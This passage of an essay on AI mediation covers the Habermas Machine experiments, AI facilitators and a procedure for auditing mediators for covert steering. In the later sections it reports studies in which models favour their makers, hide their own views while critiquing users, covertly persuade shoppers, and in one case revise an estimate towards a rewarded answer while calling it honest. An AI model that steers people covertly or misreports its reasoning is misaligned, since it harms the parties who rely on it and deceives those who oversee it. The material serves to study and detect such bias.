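2. A language model reads all five opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model reads each resident's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The program counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats this process to produce several statements.
5. The residents rank those statements themselves, and a count of their real votes decides which one goes forward.
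6. Each resident privately criticises the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the residents vote again.
7. The residents say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind language model, further trained on data from earlier groups. The drafting model was trained on statements that people had rated highly. The smaller model was trained on pairs of statements from people's rankings to give a higher score to the one the person had preferred.

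### A small election

Suppose there are only three candidate statements. One calls for a ban on Sunday work, one would allow quiet work only, and one would set no limits. The smaller model predicts these rankings:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents | Ban | Quiet work | No limits |
| Two others | No limits | Quiet work | Ban |
| The fifth | Quiet work | Ban | No limits |

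If only first choices counted, quiet work would come last with one vote. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Quiet work beats the ban three votes to two, because the residents who want no limits prefer it to a ban. It also beats the no-limits option three to two, so it wins.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others, as when the ban beats quiet work, quiet work beats no limits, and no limits beats the ban. In a three-way cycle like this, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest win. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all of them.

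A 2022 predecessor from some of the same researchers predicted how strongly each person would agree with each statement, and usually chose the one with the highest average. This makes the result depend on how strongly people seem to feel. Suppose the model predicts these scores out of 7:

| Residents | Ban | Quiet work | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Two others | 1 | 4 | 7 |
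| The fifth | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Quiet work wins again, but narrowly. If the two residents who want a ban had written more angrily about quiet work, the model might have predicted a 3 from each of them instead of a 4. Quiet work would then average 4.0, and the ban would win. The two residents' rankings would not change, so the Schulze method would still choose quiet work.

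Rankings can be manipulated too. The same two residents could write as if quiet work were the worst option. If the model then ranked it last for them, the Schulze method would produce a tie between a ban and no limits, giving them a chance of getting the ban. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the machine relies on people being sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use. Manipulation would be a bigger problem in a real dispute, where people have more to gain by exaggerating.

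### Better than an amateur

To compare the AI mediator with human ones, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. These mediators were not professionals, but they had some training in writing group statements and could earn up to about 50% more if the group preferred what they wrote.

For each question, the group saw one statement from the machine and one from the human mediator, and members preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for those statements being about 20% longer. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

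The machine only modestly outperformed amateur mediators. The comparison also left out the group's critiques, so it doesn't show how the machine would do against a human who had heard them and tried again.

Participants' critiques seem to improve the machine's statements. In the main experiments, 1,692 people in 349 groups worked only with the machine, and they preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. To check whether people simply liked whatever they had spent longer on, the researchers ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. The groups ranked those statements higher than the ones revised without critiques.

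The simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement, according to the 2026 paper. A company that just asks a general chatbot to draft a compromise leaves this step out. The small model trained on people's rankings also worked better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024, though newer models may be better at predicting what people want.

### Who changed their minds

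The researchers measured how divided each group was by asking people before and after the discussion whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". They then subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20), and one that splits three to two scores 20.

The average score rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to roughly one person changing sides for every five groups. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

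Another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their groups became no less divided. Reading a shared statement therefore seems to reduce division more than reading separate opinions does. The statement may not need to come from an AI, since an exploratory analysis found that groups also moved closer together in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the statements left out minority opinions. They used another model to turn each opinion and statement into numbers, and placed it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". If the minority's opinions are at 0 and the majority's at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

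Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. Their weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, probably because people in the minority had more to object to in the first statements. The measure is rough, because an opinion's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed.

The text moved towards the minority, but people's own views tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Some people may have heard better arguments, and others may have given in. People who saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move towards the majority, which is some evidence that the statements themselves didn't wear them down.

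Counting predicted votes equally is fair only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues noted that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write non-standard English. The predicted vote of a resident who struggles to put a view into words could also be wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

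### The UK assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment site, so they were not a cross-section of the country. The researchers therefore also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, social and economic background, and region. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine public issues. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony.

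The participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as people in the earlier groups had, and their groups became less divided. On some questions, opinion shifted the same way across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

In all these experiments, people rated each statement in the session where they first read it. The article reports no later follow-up, though in the third week of the assembly the researchers could easily have asked people whether they still endorsed their statements from the first week.

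### Whether people approve because it is a machine

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded to the study in a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science* (2025). They were concerned that participants' judgments depended on how objective the system seemed. People may trust it because they misunderstand its design, including the choice of how to count rankings. The residents in the example could get different results depending on whether the program counted first choices, averaged scores or compared statements in pairs, and none of these methods is the objective one.

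The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, that people who think the machine is neutral may not examine what it has written very carefully.

Participants in the main experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, which could have raised their approval. This can't explain why they preferred statements that used their critiques, since the machine wrote the others too. It also doesn't easily explain why groups converged even when they preferred a human's statement. Researchers could measure the effect by showing people the same statement with and without a label saying that an algorithm wrote it.

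### Whether agreement is the right goal

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine is built on the assumption that a discussion has to produce agreement. The procedure always ends with a winning statement, and the group has no way to conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers misread Habermas, who wanted people to be open to agreement but described consensus as unattainable. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more positive about AI's potential to help, but also questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces.

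Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground doesn't have to mean consensus. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people can accept it for the purposes of discussion without believing all of it. They also describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can change or reject.

This is a good answer to the objection that the statements have to hide disagreement. It is less convincing as a defense of the procedure, because an election among 16 drafts has a winner even if everyone dislikes all of them, so the mediator can never declare an impasse. The designers could fix this by adding "none of these" to the ballot or by dropping any winner that too few people endorse.

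Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes further safeguards. Each draft would have to list the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. This is only a design so far, and it is not yet known whether participants would challenge clauses in practice.

### Whether people need to talk to each other

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another. Sætra argues that deliberation depends on trust, empathy and respect between people, and notes that the study didn't measure whether participants' attitudes towards each other changed. Palomo Hernández objects that people who write opinions in private never have to defend them to anyone who disagrees.

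Privacy may help people say what they really think, since nobody can judge them for it. In surveys after the discussions, participants said they had usually influenced the outcome and had almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

In 2026, Tessler and colleagues accepted that the lack of contact between participants may be a real loss. They call it an open question whether people need to build trust with each other to accept a proposal in the long term and carry it out. The Maryland studies of human mediation give some reason for concern, because parents who spent longer in caucus were less likely to think they could work with each other. Being able to work together probably matters more to parents or neighbours than to a builder who only wants to be paid.

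An AI can also help people talk directly to each other. The 2026 paper describes a study of an automated moderator on Stanford University's online platform for group discussions. Participants rated the discussions it moderated about as highly as those with human moderators, including on whether they had considered opposing arguments.

### When an AI speaks for the weakest member

Everyone in the Habermas Machine experiments had equal standing, and everyone's opinion went through the AI. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied groups in which one person had less power than the others. They divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups made decisions by text chat, such as whom to promote to team leader.

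The instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a riskier one. The researchers also told the junior that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, though everyone received the same amount.

Each group made one decision without AI and another with it. In half the groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a mild counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half it also did this, and the junior could send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this. The researchers expected the private messages to protect juniors who were afraid to disagree openly.

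| Juniors' average | No AI | AI argues | AI argues and passes on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the AI passed on their views, juniors felt less safe disagreeing, more marginalised and less satisfied than they did without it. These differences were statistically significant, but only 12 juniors used each version of the AI.

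Lee and colleagues also conclude that passing on views raised participation, but the evidence for this is weaker. The juniors typed more without sending more messages, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The interviews suggest that the seniors didn't take the AI seriously. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors then had to watch the group dismiss their own arguments. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), two of the researchers say the juniors became invisible because the AI hid who was speaking and the group then discounted the message as AI-written. Some juniors also found it hard to wait eight messages for the AI to speak, and one thought its version of their idea was too formal.

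Juniors were happier when the AI only argued for itself, perhaps because they no longer disagreed alone. Neither version seems to have changed many decisions, since the groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

This is a reason to doubt that an AI can speak up effectively for a reluctant party, such as the Albuquerque woman with the damaged belt buckle. The businessman might have found it easier to refuse a program's request for money than hers. But he would have known that the demand came from her, whereas the seniors thought they were ignoring a machine. The juniors also had no veto, while either party to a mediation can refuse to sign. An AI mediator should probably tell people whose request it is passing on, unless that person has a good reason to keep it private.

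### Endorsing a statement and keeping a promise

A resident who endorses the statement "Sunday building work should respect the neighbours" doesn't have to do anything afterwards, and may still endorse it a year later because nothing has tested it. A builder who promises the neighbours not to work on Sundays may lose income every week, and has a reason to break the promise whenever a job runs late. If the builder still stands by the promise after a year, that is much stronger evidence of endorsement.

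Vague wording is also more useful in a group statement than in a bargain. Residents who disagree about drilling can all endorse "respect the neighbours", and Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might lead a machine to produce short, bland statements. If the builder and the homeowner agreed on "a fair price for the work", both might sign with one thinking of $5,000 and the other of $3,000, but they would be back in dispute as soon as the payment was due.

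The simulated election doesn't work for two parties either. The builder prefers any higher price and the homeowner any lower one, so any two prices tie one vote to one. The election could only rule out deals that are worse for both. For example, $4,500 with the shower repair would beat $4,000 without it by two votes to none. Someone would still have to choose how to divide the gains.

In a larger group, the election can choose an option that some people dislike. The quiet-work statement wins although two of the five residents prefer a ban and two prefer no limits. This is acceptable for a statement of the group's views, or for a rule that a town has the authority to impose, but a mediated agreement needs the consent of everyone who has to keep it.

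The machine was also trained on which statements people liked within minutes of reading them, so its training data contain no information about which ones they would still support months later. In New York's community mediation centres, the parties' satisfaction on the day didn't predict whether an agreement succeeded in the long run. To train an AI to propose lasting agreements, a developer would need data on what parties said after living with their agreements, which would take far longer to collect.

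Researchers could learn more by giving a group a decision that will affect its members. For example, residents of a street could use the machine to agree on rules for noise, with each household free to refuse, and the researchers could ask them six months later whether they still endorse the rules.

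## How a mediator can steer an outcome unnoticed

Covert steering is a mediator's undisclosed influence on an outcome in favour of a particular party, result or outside interest. Even after living with an agreement for six months, people can judge it only by what they know. A homeowner, for example, may never find out that the mediator was biased towards a high price from the start, or that it withheld a cheaper solution.

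Open advice can shift the outcome as far as hidden steering can. But if a mediator tells both parties that it favours $4,700 because the builder's case is strong, they can question its reasoning, discount its opinion or get a second one. They have no reason to do any of this if they think the mediator is neutral.

A mediator can also favour one side by accident. If an AI mediator gives too much weight to the last message it reads, and the website always asks the builder to write second, prices will rise although nobody intended it. Covert steering, by contrast, pushes towards a result that the operator or the model favours. The difference matters for fixing the problem, but the homeowner pays the same either way. The two are also hard to tell apart in language models, because training can give a model a preference that nobody chose. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026)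 uses a definition that doesn't depend on intent, calling a model's bias covert if someone who took the model's statements at face value would think its answer was unbiased.

### A price that satisfies both parties

Suppose a mediator proposes $4,700 in every dispute like the builder and homeowner's. That is $1,700 above the builder's minimum and $300 below the homeowner's maximum, so both accept, and the builder gets 85% of the $2,000 between those limits. Both may also be satisfied, since the builder got a good price and the homeowner avoided a trial without learning how little the builder would have taken.

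One $4,700 agreement isn't evidence of steering, because the midpoint isn't the only fair price and $4,700 may be reasonable if the builder's work was good. It is a problem if the mediator proposes $4,700 regardless of the quality of the work. Across 100 of these disputes, homeowners would pay builders a total of $70,000 more than if the mediator had always proposed $4,000, and the settlement rate would be the same.

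If homeowners' limits were spread evenly between $4,000 and $6,000, 35% of them would refuse a fixed price of $4,700, causing an impasse. But a mediator that learned everyone's limits in caucus could set each price 85% of the way from the builder's limit to the homeowner's. It would ask a homeowner with a $4,000 limit for $3,850, and everybody would still have a reason to accept.

### How a mediator moves the price

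The simplest method is to choose among deals that both parties would accept, as with the $4,700. A mediator can also use it to decide how joint gains are split. The shower repair costs the builder $200 and is worth $900 to the homeowner, so if the mediator suggests adding $850 to the price for it, the builder gains $650 and the homeowner gains $50.

A mediator can also keep repeating one side's figure. If the builder opens at $5,600 and the homeowner at $3,400, and the mediator begins every summary with the $5,600, the parties may start discussing how far to come down from it.

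In caucus, the mediator can stress the risks of a trial to only one party. Suppose its account of the delay and expense would persuade either party to give up another $500 to avoid them. If both parties hear it, the bargaining range widens to $2,500–$5,500, and the midpoint stays at $4,000. If only the homeowner hears it, the range is $3,000–$5,500, and the midpoint rises to $4,250. A mediator that settled the case at the midpoint would still have raised the price by $250, even if everything it said was true. The parties can't easily compare what they heard, because in litigated cases they are often "literally locked away from one another", as Coben writes in *Barnacles, Aristocracy and Truth Denial*.

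Leaving out an option is harder to spot, because the parties may never learn that it existed. The mediator might not ask about the shower or mention that an independent inspector could check the tiles. Summaries can leave things out too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models summarising public comments tended to under-represent minority positions.

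Finally, the mediator often drafts the terms. Suppose the parties agree that the homeowner will pay once the builder has fixed the shower. The draft could let either the builder or the homeowner decide when the shower counts as fixed, and two tired people may not notice which. An AI can have a lot of influence through drafting, since the one that Yang and Nyarko tested added terms besides the price to every deal.

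### A divorce mediator and two houses

Human mediators steer people too. *Selective Facilitation* (Greatbatch and Dingwall, 1989) analyses about thirteen minutes of a recorded British divorce mediation. The couple had two young children and owned two houses, the family home and one occupied by tenants. The wife was living in the family home with the children and wanted to stay. The husband was staying with his sister and wanted to sell both houses so that he and his wife could each buy another.

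When the mediator learned about the second house, she asked the husband, "You can't live in the house in Britvale?" He said it had tenants, and she asked twice whether he could get them out. She then asked whether he would regard one house each as an equal division. When he objected that the family home was worth much more, she suggested that the wife might be entitled to a larger share because her father had paid off the mortgage. The mediator never explored how selling both houses might work.

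The husband kept bringing up the sale. The mediator proposed that the couple go ahead with his maintenance payments and leave the houses for later, though he said he couldn't afford the payments without selling. When he said he was worried about how this would affect the children, she told him, "you're not proposing to take their home away", which he could hardly disagree with. She then asked the wife, but not the husband, whether she was willing to try the plan, and offered to write a summary for them and their solicitors. The husband agreed only that a letter might help.

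Greatbatch and Dingwall call this selective facilitation. The mediator gave the couple repeated chances to discuss one solution and none to discuss the other. She could have defended each remark as a question, a summary or a mere possibility, so the steering was visible only in the pattern of her remarks. Blakey (2020) similarly found that professional guidance for family mediators often disguises evaluation as facilitation.

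The case came from 45 sessions in which Greatbatch and Dingwall saw this behaviour repeatedly, but the sessions involved only three mediators, too few to show how common it is. The researchers object to pressure that clients can't see, and to mediators choosing goals for which nobody holds them accountable. The researchers don't claim that the couple would otherwise have reached a different outcome, or that the mediator acted unethically. She was protecting the children's home and the person mediators would usually regard as the weaker party.

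They also wondered whether steering leads people to make agreements they don't intend to keep, but they didn't follow up with the couple. The husband may have noticed the steering, since he said at the end that he had sometimes felt a solicitor should handle the matter. His wife would have liked more sessions.

### Where the steering comes from

An AI mediator's operator may have an interest in the outcome. If a builders' trade association paid for the service, it could give the AI standing instructions, unseen by homeowners, to favour builders. A model may also favour its maker without any such instruction. In a test by Betley and colleagues, a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI,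 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) also found that some models play down controversies about their makers. It therefore seems unwise to let a model mediate a dispute that involves its maker.

Repeat customers create another conflict of interest. A builder with fifty disputes a year is worth more to a mediation service than a homeowner who will use it once. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested whether a model's business advice favours the person it reports to. In one trial, the model calculated that ending a research programme would raise profits just enough to earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Models sometimes mentioned such a bonus, but as a business reason for the decision rather than a conflict of interest. An AI mediator might likewise treat keeping an important client as a business reason to favour that client.

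Training can also bias a model. Hale and Gratch warn that an AI mediator might not be neutral because language models learn from human writing, which contains human biases. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in a new conversation, a user who leaned one way asked for help thinking the question through. The models' replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46% of the time when the model had picked the other side, and 16% when it had picked the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view.

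A model can even deny a bias while acting on it. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the donation required an estimate of 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly calling its estimates honest. An AI mediator that tended to favour the poorer party could revise its estimate of the builder's chances in court in the same way.

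The parties can also influence the mediator by how they describe the dispute. The builder may write about an unpaid bill, and the homeowner about a botched bathroom. On questions of public policy, three of the six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested mostly adopted the user's initial position. The researchers tested one user at a time, so it isn't clear which account a model would follow when two people disagree. If it follows the more fluent account, or the one it reads first, a party with more experience of the system will have an advantage.

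### Dividing money between charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, found signs that an AI can shift a group's decision even when it is instructed to be neutral. They had groups of three divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. They count 879 participants, but these were 846 different people, because about 3% took part twice.

Each group completed three rounds. In each round, people privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations.

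In the first experiment, 204 people tried facilitators built on three different 2025 models. In the second, 675 people did one round without a facilitator and one with each of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion, and the other asked a question when it detected a problem, such as a quiet member or a hasty agreement.

| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Problem-spotting AI |
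|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement during discussion (on a 0 to 100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Inequality in how often members spoke (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Share given to Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they had little room to, since at least half of the groups without a facilitator ended with the maximum score. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar preference among groups of three in which each member had different information.

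Many people who preferred a facilitator said it had made the discussion more inclusive, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. The term may overstate the effect, because people felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one when they rated each round just after it ended. The impression of inclusion appeared mainly when they explained their preference at the end.

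The change in donations is more worrying. With the problem-spotting facilitator, people gave Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget than without a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues think facilitators shift allocations by repeating unusual proposals, which makes those proposals seem more legitimate.

One conversation from the first experiment shows how this could happen. One member wanted to give two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' housing charity 20%. Another had given the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing, but was willing to change. The facilitator kept returning to the 50/50/0 split, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for "a smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. Within three minutes of the facilitator's first message, all three members had agreed to give the orphans nothing. However, they all already preferred the animal charities,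 so they might have agreed on the same split without the facilitator.

The study's main measure was agreement, and the researchers had also planned to compare preferences, but they describe their analyses of donations and turn-taking as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual significance test by chance. The drop for Global Fund for Women passed a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001), but the comparison uses only people's final allocations, so some of the gap could have existed before the discussions began. Repeating unusual proposals doesn't explain why both facilitators moved the same charity down. Another experiment should test the effect on this charity before anyone relies on the 5.5-point figure.

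A researcher who measured only agreement would have missed the shift. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when AIs took part as ordinary members. Groups that were 12.5% AI and groups that were 75% AI reached about the same level of agreement on how to describe an abstract shape. But the mostly human groups used words like "rabbit", while the mostly AI groups used words like "triangle".

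### Shoppers who didn't notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked people choosing an e-book whether they had noticed any steering, which Parisi and colleagues didn't ask. The 2,012 participants used either a search page or a chatbot, and the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it had instructions to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. When it also had instructions to hide what it was doing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and 14.6% reported noticing bias. That is not much higher than the rate when the chatbot only changed the order of the books, which was roughly one in ten, as implied by the paper's other figures.

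Warning people and labelling the sponsored books didn't help much, as 55.5% still chose one. People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the chatbots raised doubts about the other books or barely described them. This is only a correlation, but these tactics resemble those of a mediator who stresses the risks of one option and says little about another.

The researchers then offered people $1 in place of their book. People the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else, roughly a third of the time. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and asked again, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

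The exact figures probably don't carry over to mediation. These chatbots were instructed to promote something, the choice mattered little, and nobody was arguing the other side. A homeowner with thousands of dollars at stake has more reason to be suspicious, and may have a lawyer who objects. But shoppers could look at the other books, while a homeowner can't see the builder's limit or what the mediator told the builder in caucus. People may also be less wary of a mediator than of a shop. So steering could be easier or harder to notice in mediation, but a court shouldn't assume the parties will report it.

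### What later endorsement can reveal

Asking people whether they would sign again can reveal that a mediator pushed someone past their limit, but only if that person later learns enough to realise this happened.

| Price | What the mediator did | Homeowner's gain over no agreement | Would the homeowner sign again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | Proposed the midpoint | $1,000 | Probably |
| $4,700 | Secretly favoured builders | $300 | Probably |
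| $5,300 | Exaggerated the cost of a trial | −$300 | Probably, until they learn what a trial really costs |

A homeowner who pays $4,700 won't later discover that they were told anything false about the trial, and the agreement is better for them than no agreement. All 100 homeowners in the earlier example could truthfully say they would sign again, even though they paid $70,000 more in total than they would have at the midpoint. High ratings for procedural fairness wouldn't reveal the extra $70,000 either.

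Telling the homeowner both limits and how the mediator chose its figure would make the answer more informed, but it could still be yes, as it was for most of the people who had kept their books. A homeowner who learns that the mediator favoured builders may still prefer paying $4,700 to going to court. It would help to ask separately whether they would choose the same mediator again.

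## How to test a mediator for covert steering

Covert steering rarely shows in a single mediation, so an auditor has to run many. This is easier with an AI mediator than with a human, who would recognise a dispute the second time. An auditor can give the AI the same dispute five hundred times, then change a single fact and give it another five hundred times.

The procedure has six steps. It starts with invented disputes, where the auditor sets each party's limit and can read every caucus, and ends with real ones.

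### Step 1: Write down what neutral means

Steering moves an outcome away from the one a neutral mediator would have reached, so the auditor has to decide what the neutral outcome is. The simplest standard is the midpoint between the two parties' limits. If the builder would accept as little as $3,000 and the homeowner would pay up to $5,000, the midpoint is $4,000. This standard works only when the auditor knows both limits, and it doesn't account for the reasons behind them. If the builder is short of rent money and would accept $1,500, the midpoint falls to $3,250, even though the work is no worse.

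Another standard is the result the parties reach without a mediator. By this standard, Yang and Nyarko's AI hardly steered on price, since it almost always kept the price from each pair's own deal, though its extra terms could still have favoured one side. But the unmediated result also reflects the parties' unequal bargaining skill and confidence. A mediator that helped the Albuquerque woman with the damaged belt buckle ask for money would have changed that result, and few people would object.

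The auditor can also ask a panel of experienced mediators or judges to read the file and name a price. Experts disagree about hard cases, though. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases in which the judges had split as its legal questions without an agreed answer. A panel should therefore give a range, such as $3,600 to $4,400. Its members may also share a bias, as some of the Albuquerque mediators seem to have.

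These standards can conflict. Suppose the equal split is $4,000, builders and homeowners settle at $4,300 on average when left alone, and the panel's average is $3,800. A mediator that averages $4,200 is $200 too high by the equal split, $100 too low by the unmediated average and $400 too high by the panel's average. An operator accused of favouring builders would prefer the unmediated standard. The auditor should therefore choose a standard and publish it before running any disputes, along with the smallest shift that would matter.

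### Step 2: Run role-swap tests

A role-swap test runs the same dispute with the parties' identities exchanged, to see whether the proposed outcome changes. People can use the test without knowing the right outcome, as long as they agree on which facts shouldn't affect it.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests models on 3,000 short invented decisions in ten fields, such as whether to interview a job applicant. Each decision comes in two versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as whether the person is named James Smith or Jamal Washington. The researchers also built 300 cases from real criminal records, and GPT-5.2 changed its decision more often on these than the models did on the invented ones. Invented disputes may therefore understate a mediator's bias, so an auditor should include some based on real files.

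To test whether the mediator is biased towards builders, the auditor needs a mirror-image dispute in which the homeowner claims $6,000 from the builder, perhaps for unfinished work. Swapping only the names would test for a bias about surnames, because the builder would still be the claimant. In both disputes, the evidence should be equally strong, and the claimant should be willing to accept as little as $3,000 and the other side to pay up to $5,000.

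The order in which the parties write also needs to vary. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four language models chose the better of two texts, then chose again with the order reversed. Depending on the model, 24% to 53% of the choices went to the same position both times, so the model switched texts just because the order had changed.

Suppose a mediator adds $300 in favour of builders and $200 in favour of whoever writes last. Running all four versions of the dispute would give these average prices:

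| Who is claiming | Who writes last | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Builder | $4,500 |
| Builder | Homeowner | $4,100 |
| Homeowner | Builder | $3,500 |
| Homeowner | Homeowner | $3,900 |

Builders who claim get $4,300 on average and homeowners who claim get $3,700. The bias towards builders is half of that $600 gap, or $300. An auditor who always let the builder write last would see only the $4,500 and $3,500 figures and put the bias at $500.

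If the mediator favoured claimants instead, both kinds of claimant would get the same high price, so the auditor could not detect the bias from the swap. They would have to compare the average price with the standard from step 1.

An auditor can also swap which side has the better-written arguments. Suttle and Lillis had several language models write arguments for each side of their cases, then measured how much a model's decision depended on which writer had argued for which side. The same test on a mediator would show whether the price depends on the facts or on the quality of the writing.

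If swapping one fact about the parties makes no difference, the mediator may be impartial, or its bias may depend on a different fact. Betley and colleagues make this point about their own tests. A mediator could treat builders and homeowners alike but favour companies that bring it fifty disputes a year. The auditor therefore needs to swap several facts, including whether a party is a repeat customer, has a lawyer or writes fluent English.

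### Step 3: Repeat matched disputes and compare the outcomes

A language model's proposals vary from run to run, so one pair of swapped disputes provides very little evidence. The auditor has to run many pairs and compare the two sets of outcomes.

Betley and colleagues use a simple formula to estimate how many runs a bias affected. Suppose a mediator proposes more than $4,000 in 50% of runs, but in 70% when the file mentions that the builder belongs to the association that pays for the service. The estimate is

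(0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 40%.

If the bias pushed the price above $4,000 in 40% of runs and the other 60% split evenly above and below that price, 70% of runs would end above $4,000. The formula can't identify which runs the bias affected, so a homeowner who paid $4,300 would know only that the mediator was biased in a good share of disputes like theirs.

To work out how many disputes a test needs, it helps to put every price on a scale from 0 (the builder's limit) to 100 (the homeowner's limit). Each point is then worth $20. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points, which means that about two-thirds of prices fall within $400 of the average. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5.5 points, or $110, which is the size of the largest shift in the charity experiment. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of disputes in each arm is

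*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 5.5² ≈ 208.

Testing several outcomes at once requires more disputes. An auditor might check nine, such as the price, the payment date and who does the repairs. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by nine, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 2.773.

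| Shift to detect | Outcomes tested | Disputes per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 points ($110) | 1 | 208 |
| 5.5 points ($110) | 9 | 346 |
| 2 points ($40) | 1 | about 1,570 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of disputes needed to detect it. Fewer than ten disputes per arm would usually be enough to detect a mediator that always proposed $4,700, which is 35 points above the midpoint. A role-swap test also needs fewer disputes, because the gap between the two versions is twice the bias. A 5.5-point bias towards builders produces an 11-point gap, which 52 disputes per arm are enough to detect.

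Experiments with people can rarely be this large. *An experiment on algorithmic mediation* calculates that 120 people per condition give an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which would be 8 points here. The chance of detecting a 5.5-point difference would be only about 57%.

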